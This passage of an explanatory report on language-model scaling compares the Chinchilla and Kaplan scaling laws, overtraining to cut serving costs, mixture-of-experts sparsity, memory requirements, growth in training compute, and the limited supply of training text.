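Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction on a large model. Using three methods, they estimated that the best size for Gopher's training budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion. They chose the upper end and trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has as many layers as Gopher but half the width, and they trained it on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions.

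| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | | |
| TriviaQA, factual recall, no examples | 67.0 | 52.8 | 64.3 | |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag, most plausible continuation | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
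| Winogrande, what a pronoun refers to | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |

Chinchilla scored highest in every row, although Megatron-Turing NLG has more than seven times as many parameters. On MMLU, it beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

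Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, yet it answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. This is surprising if one thinks of parameters as storage for facts. Presumably Gopher hadn't been trained on enough text to fill that storage.

Other differences between the models complicate the comparison. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on tests of pure text prediction, where this overlap is most likely to matter. DeepMind also used a better training algorithm for Chinchilla and stored its parameters more precisely during training. In a trial with 680-million-parameter models, these two changes alone gave a clear improvement. They probably explain some of Chinchilla's lead, but Hoffmann and colleagues don't estimate how much.

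A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, OpenAI's law gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and DeepMind's training-curve method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly each size, with the same settings and the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one ended with the lower error.

### What each law recommends for GPT-3's budget

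GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Under the 20-token rule, D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and the best size is

N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

with about 1 trillion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues' formula is

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C_min^0.73

C_min is the compute, in petaflop/s-days, that training would take if the model processed very few tokens per step, which would use less compute but take longer. At the recommended step size, a compromise between compute and time, C_min is half the actual compute, or about 1,820 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. The formula then gives about 310 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute to train on 170 billion tokens. Halving the budget also reproduces the 4.68 billion parameters that DeepMind calculated for its small experiment. Porian and colleagues instead put the whole budget into the formula, which would give about 520 billion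 parameters for GPT-3.

| Budget | Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's | Kaplan's law | 310 billion | 170 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3's | GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| GPT-3's | 20-token rule | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |
| 100 times GPT-3's | Kaplan's law | 9 trillion | 580 billion | 0.06 |
| 100 times GPT-3's | 20-token rule | 510 billion | 10 trillion | 20 |

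The optimal model sizes under the two laws differ by a factor of 6 at GPT-3's compute budget and by a factor of almost 18 at a hundred times that budget. If developers had kept following Kaplan's law, a hundredfold increase in compute would have led them to a dense model with 9 trillion parameters. GPT-3's actual size lies between the two. OpenAI made it smaller than its own researchers' law implied and trained it on more text.

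The corrected DeepMind formula also suggests that the wrong split between parameters and data would have wasted a larger share of compute as budgets grew. A model with the best split could have matched GPT-3's error using about 60% of GPT-3's compute. At the same budget, matching the model that Kaplan's law recommends would have taken about a third of the compute. At a hundred times that budget, it would take only about 9%. That last figure is a long extrapolation, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits poorly for models with very few tokens per parameter. They left out five such runs, whose errors were unusually high, so the formula may underestimate the error of the model Kaplan's law recommends.

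### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning rate was a main cause. The learning rate determines how far each training step shifts the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models and also used results from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those results were worse than a schedule of the right length would have produced, so short training runs looked less effective than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

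Two groups tested these explanations in 2024. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then changed one thing at a time. They got very similar results on two collections of text. The table shows the results for one of them, a large set of web pages.

| Setup | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
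| OpenAI's settings | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer as well | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune other settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The final layer is the matrix that produces the scores for the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it and the embeddings out of their counts of model size and compute. In the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained, this omits about 90% of the arithmetic. Small models therefore seem smaller and seem to use less compute than they do, which makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

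The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. For a small model, that could be longer than the entire optimal training run. Small models therefore needed more training data than they should have, which inflated the optimal amount of data for small budgets. Because the amount was too high for small budgets, it appeared to grow slowly with the budget, and the optimal model size appeared to grow quickly.

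DeepMind's own explanation, the learning-rate schedule, mattered least. Giving every run its own schedule lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup matched the Chinchilla law without lowering the learning rate at all. The remaining gap came from other settings, especially the number of tokens per step. OpenAI's standard was about half a million, so the best training run for a small model ended after a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. With everything corrected, Porian and colleagues' law predicted a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size for Chinchilla's training budget.

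*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. It removed the embedding parameters and their compute from DeepMind's formula. Over the range of model sizes that OpenAI had studied, this gave an exponent of 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. In the paper's experiment with five models of at most 4.6 million parameters, counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

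The two studies differ on how much of the gap the counting explains. It accounts for about 40% in Porian and colleagues' experiments and practically all of it in the other paper. They differ partly because Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88, while the other paper explains the adjusted 0.73. Both agree that the learning-rate schedule was a minor factor and that OpenAI's counting would have had little effect if its models had been larger. Because they were very small, the counting distorted the law that encouraged developers to build huge models.

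Researchers are still refining the formulas. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) describes formulas fitted to models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Kaplan's formula explained 50% of the variation in error on average, and DeepMind's explained 78%. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of both formulas. On one set of training runs, its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of DeepMind's. DeepMind's formula may well be replaced, but this later work does not revive the advice to put most new compute into model size.

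### Parameters still grow with the square root of compute

The Chinchilla law is often taken as a reason for models to stop growing, but it only makes them grow more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the budgets at which larger dense models become the best choice:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 1.5 trillion |
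| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 12 | 3.7 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 110 | 11 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 400 | 21 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 41,000 | 216 trillion |

A developer who switched from OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's would first make its models much smaller. Model size would then rise with compute, reaching GPT-3's size at 12 times GPT-3's compute and Megatron-Turing NLG's size at about 110 times GPT-3's compute. Erdil therefore calls the switch a one-time effect, which can explain why models shrank but is no reason to expect them to keep shrinking.

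The later growth would still be far slower than before 2021. For parameters to grow tenfold a year, compute would have to grow a hundredfold a year under the Chinchilla law, compared with 23-fold under Kaplan's. Parameters may grow even more slowly than the square root of compute, because Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size rose a little more slowly at their highest budgets. The amounts of text in the last column may also be hard to find.

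Both laws describe dense models, so neither directly limits the total parameter counts of sparse ones. The laws also leave out the cost of running a trained model, so a company with millions of users has good reason to choose a smaller model than the Chinchilla law recommends.

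## Why did running costs shrink models, and why are totals rising again?

The Chinchilla law gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a developer also pays every time someone uses the model. Serving users takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, but with enough users, serving takes more operations in total than training did. It is then cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla law prescribes, a practice called overtraining.

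### Adding the cost of serving

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated how much smaller the model should be. They fixed the prediction error that a model has to reach, then looked for the size N and the number of training tokens D that reach it with the least computation:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

T is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime, including both their requests and its answers.

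Making the model 1% larger raises the whole sum by 1%, while training on 1% more tokens raises only the first term. At the best size, both changes must lower the error equally per unit of compute, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/3D)

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the condition is the one behind the Chinchilla law. If T is three times D, serving takes as much compute as training and the bracket equals 2. Enlarging the model is then worthwhile only if it lowers the error at least twice as much as the same percentage of extra data would. Extra parameters help small models more than large ones, so the best size goes down.

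The equation has no general algebraic solution, but a computer can solve it numerically. Suppose a developer wants the quality that the law predicts for a 70-billion-parameter model with 4.26 trillion training tokens. The row for 10 trillion served tokens is Sardana and colleagues' result, and the other rows follow from their formula and constants.

| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Total compute (FLOP) | Saving compared with 70 billion parameters |
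|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | |
| 1 trillion | 63 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Under 1% |
| 10 trillion | 42 billion | 7.9 trillion | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
| 100 trillion | 23 billion | 24 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 50% |

The 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 1.4 × 10²⁴ to serve 10 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs slightly more for training, 2.0 × 10²⁴, but only 0.8 × 10²⁴ to serve the same number of tokens.

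These figures use DeepMind's published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants make the effect stronger. With them, the 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3 trillion training tokens, so serving 10 trillion tokens accounts for most of its total cost. The best replacement, a model with about 33 billion parameters trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, reduces that total by about 29%.

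Counting operations also understates the dollar cost of serving a model. Chips typically reach 40% to 60% of their top speed in training, but sometimes only about 1% when generating an answer, because they produce tokens one at a time and spend most of the time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% for training and processing requests, and 1% for generating answers. For 10 trillion served tokens, the cheapest model then has 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, and costs $24 million in total instead of $52 million. A service that handles many users at once would use its chips more efficiently, so its cheapest model would be somewhat larger.

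All this depends on small models continuing to learn from enormous amounts of text. To test this, the researchers trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The error was still falling at the end of the longest runs, which is evidence against an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never catch up. But only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, and long training helped less than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict. The last row of the table, at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, therefore probably overstates how well small models perform.

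The developer must also guess the demand before training starts. The formula treats that demand as fixed, although a smaller model answers faster and may attract more users.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's 70-billion-parameter models are a clear case of overtraining. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or 214 per parameter. Training compute rose 7.5-fold, to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a model of the same size. Under the 20-token rule, Meta would have used that compute to train a model with about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, and that model would take more than three times as much arithmetic to run.

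The equation can also give the demand that would justify Llama 3's size. With DeepMind's published constants, 70 billion parameters is the best size for a model that will serve about 19 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the model would have to serve about 66 trillion. Either number is plausible for a popular model that anyone can download, but nobody knows the real total.

Meta kept building larger models, including a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. But developers could now spend far more on training a model of a given size and get a better one that cost no more to run.

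### Distillation, reasoning and synthetic data

Erdil thinks the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised developers and gave them a strong reason to overtrain. Apart from this and the switch to the Chinchilla law, he names three developments that favoured smaller models.

One is distillation, which Google had already tried with its Switch models. The simplest way is to have the large model write text and train the small model on it. A developer with access to the large model's inner workings can also use the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Ordinary text contains only the token that actually came next, so the probabilities let the small model also learn which other tokens were nearly right. Erdil thinks that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models, though neither company has confirmed it. If he is right, the largest model a company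 has trained may be bigger than any it sells.

Models also shrank because they began to reason at length before answering. A chatbot used to be fast enough if it wrote at about the speed people read. If it writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for each one the user sees, a speed of 55 tokens a second, about the maximum for GPT-4 Turbo, leaves only 5 visible tokens a second. This makes speed more valuable, and smaller models are faster. Reasoning also multiplies the number of tokens served. In the table above, going from 10 to 100 trillion tokens cuts the best size from 42 to 23 billion parameters.

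The third is synthetic data, text that a model generates for training. Developers can spend a lot of compute generating each token, for instance by having a model work through hard problems and keeping the best solutions. They can then put additional compute into better data instead of a larger model, while keeping the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Erdil compares this to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from games it played against itself.

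Moonshot AI tested a modest form of synthetic data, reworded text, for Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model of 2025. In an experiment reported in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), an early version of the model trained on text from Wikipedia. When it trained on the original text ten times, it scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. It scored 28.9%, with no additional parameters, when it instead trained once on each of ten different rewordings.

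Erdil does not estimate how much each cause contributed. Overtraining is the easiest to confirm, because developers of open-weight models often disclose how many tokens they trained on. For the closed models, all these explanations are inferences from prices and speeds.

### What Altman said about giant models

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Sam Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", as quoted by Meyer (2023) in Fortune. Musto (2023), in *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*, a report for Fox News, gives the wording as "these, like, giant, giant models". In both versions, Altman adds that OpenAI will make models "better in other ways".

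Altman's remark is weaker than Musto's headline. He was talking about where improvements would come from, and he did not say that models had reached a maximum size. Landymore's *CEO of OpenAI Says Making Models Bigger Is Already Played Out* reports that he even allowed that parameter counts might rise further. He complained that people paid too much attention to them.

The remark seems to have been right about OpenAI's next steps, since GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4. But he had not committed to opposing larger systems for good. The Decoder reported that at a later event at Stanford, he argued that the data clearly supports continued scaling. Scaling can mean more compute or training data as well as more parameters, however.

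### Adding parameters without adding arithmetic

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because he thought demand would probably not jump so sharply again and better hardware would make larger models affordable. He also thought very small models might lose track of long texts or miss patterns needed for harder problems, however long they reasoned.

Sparse models made it cheaper to add parameters. Since N in the formula for total compute counts only active parameters, a developer can add experts and leave both terms almost unchanged. *MoRE* (2026) lists the dimensions of several large sparse models. Mixtral 8x22B, from 2024, has 141 billion total parameters and 39 billion active, and uses 2 of 8 experts for each token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active, and uses 8 of 384 experts. Kimi K2 therefore has about seven times as many total parameters as Mixtral 8x22B but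 needs less arithmetic per token.

The paper *Kimi K2* reports that the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is about 480 tokens per active parameter, more than twice the ratio of Llama 3 70B, but only 15 per total parameter. Judged by running costs, K2 is a small, heavily overtrained model, but it stores fifteen times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B.

### How sparse should a model be?

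Several groups have tried to find the best balance. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained sparse models with fixed amounts of compute, varying their total size and the share of experts left inactive for each token, and fitted a smooth surface to the results. At every compute budget, as the share of inactive experts rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower error. Each token took less arithmetic, so the same compute could process more training tokens. With no limit on total parameters, the best choice was to leave nearly all the experts inactive.

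When the total parameter count is limited, making a model sparser eventually hurts its performance, because a small model that leaves most of its experts idle does too little arithmetic per token to work well. Abnar and colleagues found that the best share of idle experts rises with total size but falls as the training budget grows.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) quantified that limit in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* by fitting a formula to more than 280 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Their sparse models send each token to one expert. For a training budget of 10²² FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. With 32 experts, the best model has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens. These absolute sizes deserve some caution, because the dense model gets fewer than 5 tokens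 per parameter, far below the 20-token rule.

They then calculated the best number of experts for three amounts of memory, assuming 16 bits per parameter and leaving room for the data the model stores about the text it has already processed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (one gaming chip) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
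| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

A larger training budget favours a larger network, which soon leaves no room for more experts on a small chip. On an eight-chip server, a sparse model is still the best choice at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Sparse models can outperform dense ones without using more memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues compared a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters to sparse models with two or four experts, the same total parameters and the same training compute. The sparse models reached a lower error and needed 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token to run, respectively. Because they had fewer active parameters, they could train on more text for the same compute. Training a sparse model is an alternative to overtraining a small dense one, and it worked better in these tests.

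Moonshot tested much sparser models. *Kimi K2* defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number in use. The team always used 8 experts per token, plus one that processes every token, and varied the total. Larger totals consistently lowered the error. To reach the same error, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Doubling sparsity from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32, therefore saved about 17% of the training compute each time, with no sign yet of diminishing returns.

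Moonshot stopped at 48 because more experts make the system harder to build and run. Kimi K2 closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, but has 50% more experts, 54% more total parameters and 13% fewer active ones. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with each other, evidently to limit running costs. In its experiments, doubling the heads lowered the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but it would have increased the computation needed to run K2 on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

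In 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Tencent's researchers also found that the best share of active parameters falls as the total grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reproduced Apple's trends at five training budgets. The South Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor. The increase raised the total to 688 billion parameters and left 33 billion active.

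The experiments are small compared with the models they are supposed to guide. Moonshot ran its sparsity tests at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, while training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴. A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee an equal gain on every task. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same prediction error. They suspect the sparser models do too little arithmetic per token for such tasks. In their tests, reasoning in steps before answering helped sparse models more than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that sparse models also overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data.

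### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in 2026. According to Kimi (2026), the company's own site, Moonshot's had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, so its sparsity by Moonshot's measure is 56, compared with 48 for K2.

K3 has so many experts partly because of a design that *LatentMoE* (2026) introduced. Before a token reaches the experts, the model compresses the token's list of numbers into a shorter one. If the shorter list is a quarter as long, each expert needs about a quarter as many parameters. The model can then store four times as many experts and use four times as many per token, with about the same memory and arithmetic. The paper reports better results than standard sparse designs in tests on models with up to 95 billion parameters.

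K3, however, uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, a slightly larger share than K2's 3.1%, so greater sparsity doesn't explain its larger total. Moonshot built a larger network and accepted about three times as much arithmetic per token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this is the developer's own figure and combines the effects of the design, the data and the training method.

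### How much memory a trillion parameters needs

Inactive parameters still take up memory. A trillion parameters take 1,000 GB at 8 bits each, or 500 GB at 4 bits. An eight-chip server with 80 GB per chip has 640 GB, and 72 such chips have 5,760 GB. Real 72-chip racks use newer chips with more memory, so the last column overstates how full they would be.

| Total parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory needed | Eight chips | 72 chips |
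|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | Doesn't fit | 17% full |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 78% full | 9% full |
| 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2,800 GB | Doesn't fit | 49% full |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | Doesn't fit | 24% full |

The parameters can't take up all the memory, because a model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a text so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. With GPT-3's dimensions, these results take up nearly 10 GB at 16 bits for a single text of 2,048 tokens. Newer models store them more compactly, but they also process far longer texts, and a server handles many texts at once.

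Lower precision has made room for much larger models. The eight-chip server could hold at most 320 billion parameters at 16 bits each, but 1.28 trillion at 4 bits. Kimi's model card for K3 lists 4-bit parameters, so storing them would realistically take 1.4 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of two of these servers.

Fitting the model into memory is less of a problem for a large provider, which needs many chips to serve its users anyway. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running K2 on 128 Nvidia H200 chips, with separate groups of chips for reading requests and writing answers. Each group needs its own copy of the model. Two copies at 8 bits per parameter, spread evenly, would take only about 16 GB per chip. Someone who wants to run K2 for a few users needs nearly as much memory for the parameters but spreads the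 cost over far fewer people.

In Moonshot's experiments, doubling the number of experts cut training compute by about 17%, but it nearly doubles the memory each running copy of the model needs. If memory becomes more expensive and arithmetic doesn't, fewer experts are worth their cost. If the price per gigabyte doubled, that would cancel what a developer saves on memory by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8. Higher prices would hurt small users most and favour providers that can serve many customers from one copy.

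## Has progress come from compute and data instead?

The largest disclosed parameter count has grown about 10% a year since Wu Dao 2.0. Over roughly the same years, the compute used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year. Much of that compute went into training on more text. But the best models of 2024 and 2025 were often not the ones trained with the most compute, so bigger training runs can't explain all the progress either.

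### The growth of training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (last updated November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The estimate is based on the top five models at any time, whose trend line has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch's data, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Growth between those two models averages 4.2-fold a year, near the low end of the interval, though GPT-3 was itself a big jump for 2020.

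Developers increased training compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Most of the growth came from spending more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth.

Forecasts of this trend have been fairly accurate. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) expected the top models to pass 10²⁶ FLOP during 2024 if growth continued at fourfold a year. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to do so, in February 2025.

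Estimates for models newer than Grok 4 are rougher. A contributor to the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Claude Mythos was trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation assumes 200,000 H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, running for three months at 40% of their top speed. That comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.5 times Grok 4's compute, which would put Mythos slightly below the fivefold trend. Anthropic publishes none of these inputs, so each is a guess, and halving the number of chips or the training time would halve the estimate.

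### The apparent stall of 2018 to 2021

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11-fold a year. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) argued that this trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest run had doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. To keep up with the trend, someone would have needed to train a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 to $1.5 billion.

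The result depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) replied that both OpenAI and Lyzhov had used few models and assumed that all of them followed one trend. Their dataset had 123 systems, and they split the recent ones into two groups. Compute for ordinary models doubled about every six months both before and after 2016. A second group, which used far more compute, appeared in late 2015, and its compute doubled about every ten months. On this reading, AlphaGo Zero was an early member of the second group, and language models didn't catch up with it until 2020.

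The split is weak because Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the compute-heavy models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice. The group had fewer than 20 models, and they write that they aren't confident in the distinction. They also looked only at record-setting models. Since 2015 the record had doubled about once a year with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, and about every seven or eight months without them. They didn't rule out a real slowdown among the biggest models, and they suggested four possible causes: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets and unpublished models.

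Both sides look partly right today. The record for training compute soon rose again, so there was no lasting stall, but OpenAI's trend of doubling every 3.4 months did end. If it had continued after GPT-3, the record would have reached about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025, roughly 170 times the compute of Grok 4.

### Dividing the growth between parameters and tokens

Under the 6ND rule, the growth in training compute equals the growth in active parameters times the growth in tokens. The table compares several models whose sizes have been disclosed with GPT-3.

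| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters, multiple of GPT-3 | Tokens, multiple | Compute, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
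| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 | 50 | 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.21 | 49 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.18 | 52 | 9 |

From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V3, training compute rose about tenfold. Active parameters fell nearly fivefold, but training tokens rose about fiftyfold. In orders of magnitude, parameters contributed about −0.7 and tokens +1.7, for a total of 1.0. Even for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model more than twice the size of GPT-3, tokens account for over four fifths of the growth in compute since GPT-3 on this logarithmic scale.

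The pattern may be changing. Kimi K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2, which is a year older. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same number of tokens as K2, training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and all the growth in compute came from parameters. If compute instead grew fivefold, in line with the trend for frontier models, K3 was trained on about 24 trillion tokens, about 50% more than K2. Parameters would still account for nearly three quarters of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

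This breakdown shows where the arithmetic went but doesn't explain why the models improved. It leaves out inactive parameters, even though DeepSeek-V3 stores nearly four times as many parameters as GPT-3. It also leaves out better training methods and better text.

### More compute did not always mean a better model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0, though DeepSeek-V3 used about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes this to improvements in the model's design, including its use of experts. It also estimates that new techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality to about a third each year.

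The same is true of closed models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores 141.8 on the ECI, a large improvement on GPT-4's 126.2, with perhaps 1.7 times the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, based on Anthropic's comments about its cost. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

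So fivefold growth applies to the models that took the most compute, while growth among the best models was slower for much of this period. Better methods therefore explain a large part of the progress, but researchers need compute to test them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, and less for final training runs and serving users. Estimates of training compute cover only the final run, so they understate how much progress depended on access to chips.

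### How much text is left?

The number of training tokens grew about 2.3-fold a year from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V3, but that growth can't continue indefinitely. In 2024 Villalobos and other researchers at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. If training sets kept growing at the earlier pace from DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion by mid-2028.

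How soon the text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. A model trained on more tokens per parameter exhausts the stock at a much smaller size. The table assumes a stock of 300 trillion tokens and fivefold annual growth since Grok 4, and gives dates for three ratios of tokens to parameters.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Date |
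|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 54 | Early 2028 |
| 214 (as for Llama 3 70B) | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 | Mid-2026 |
| 480 (as for Kimi K2) | 625 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 | Early 2026 |

A developer with 10²⁷ FLOP or more can't train a model the way Moonshot trained Kimi K2, because there isn't enough text. The extra compute has to go into more active parameters, more passes over the same text, or something other than ordinary text prediction. This scarcity is a reason to expect active parameter counts to rise again.

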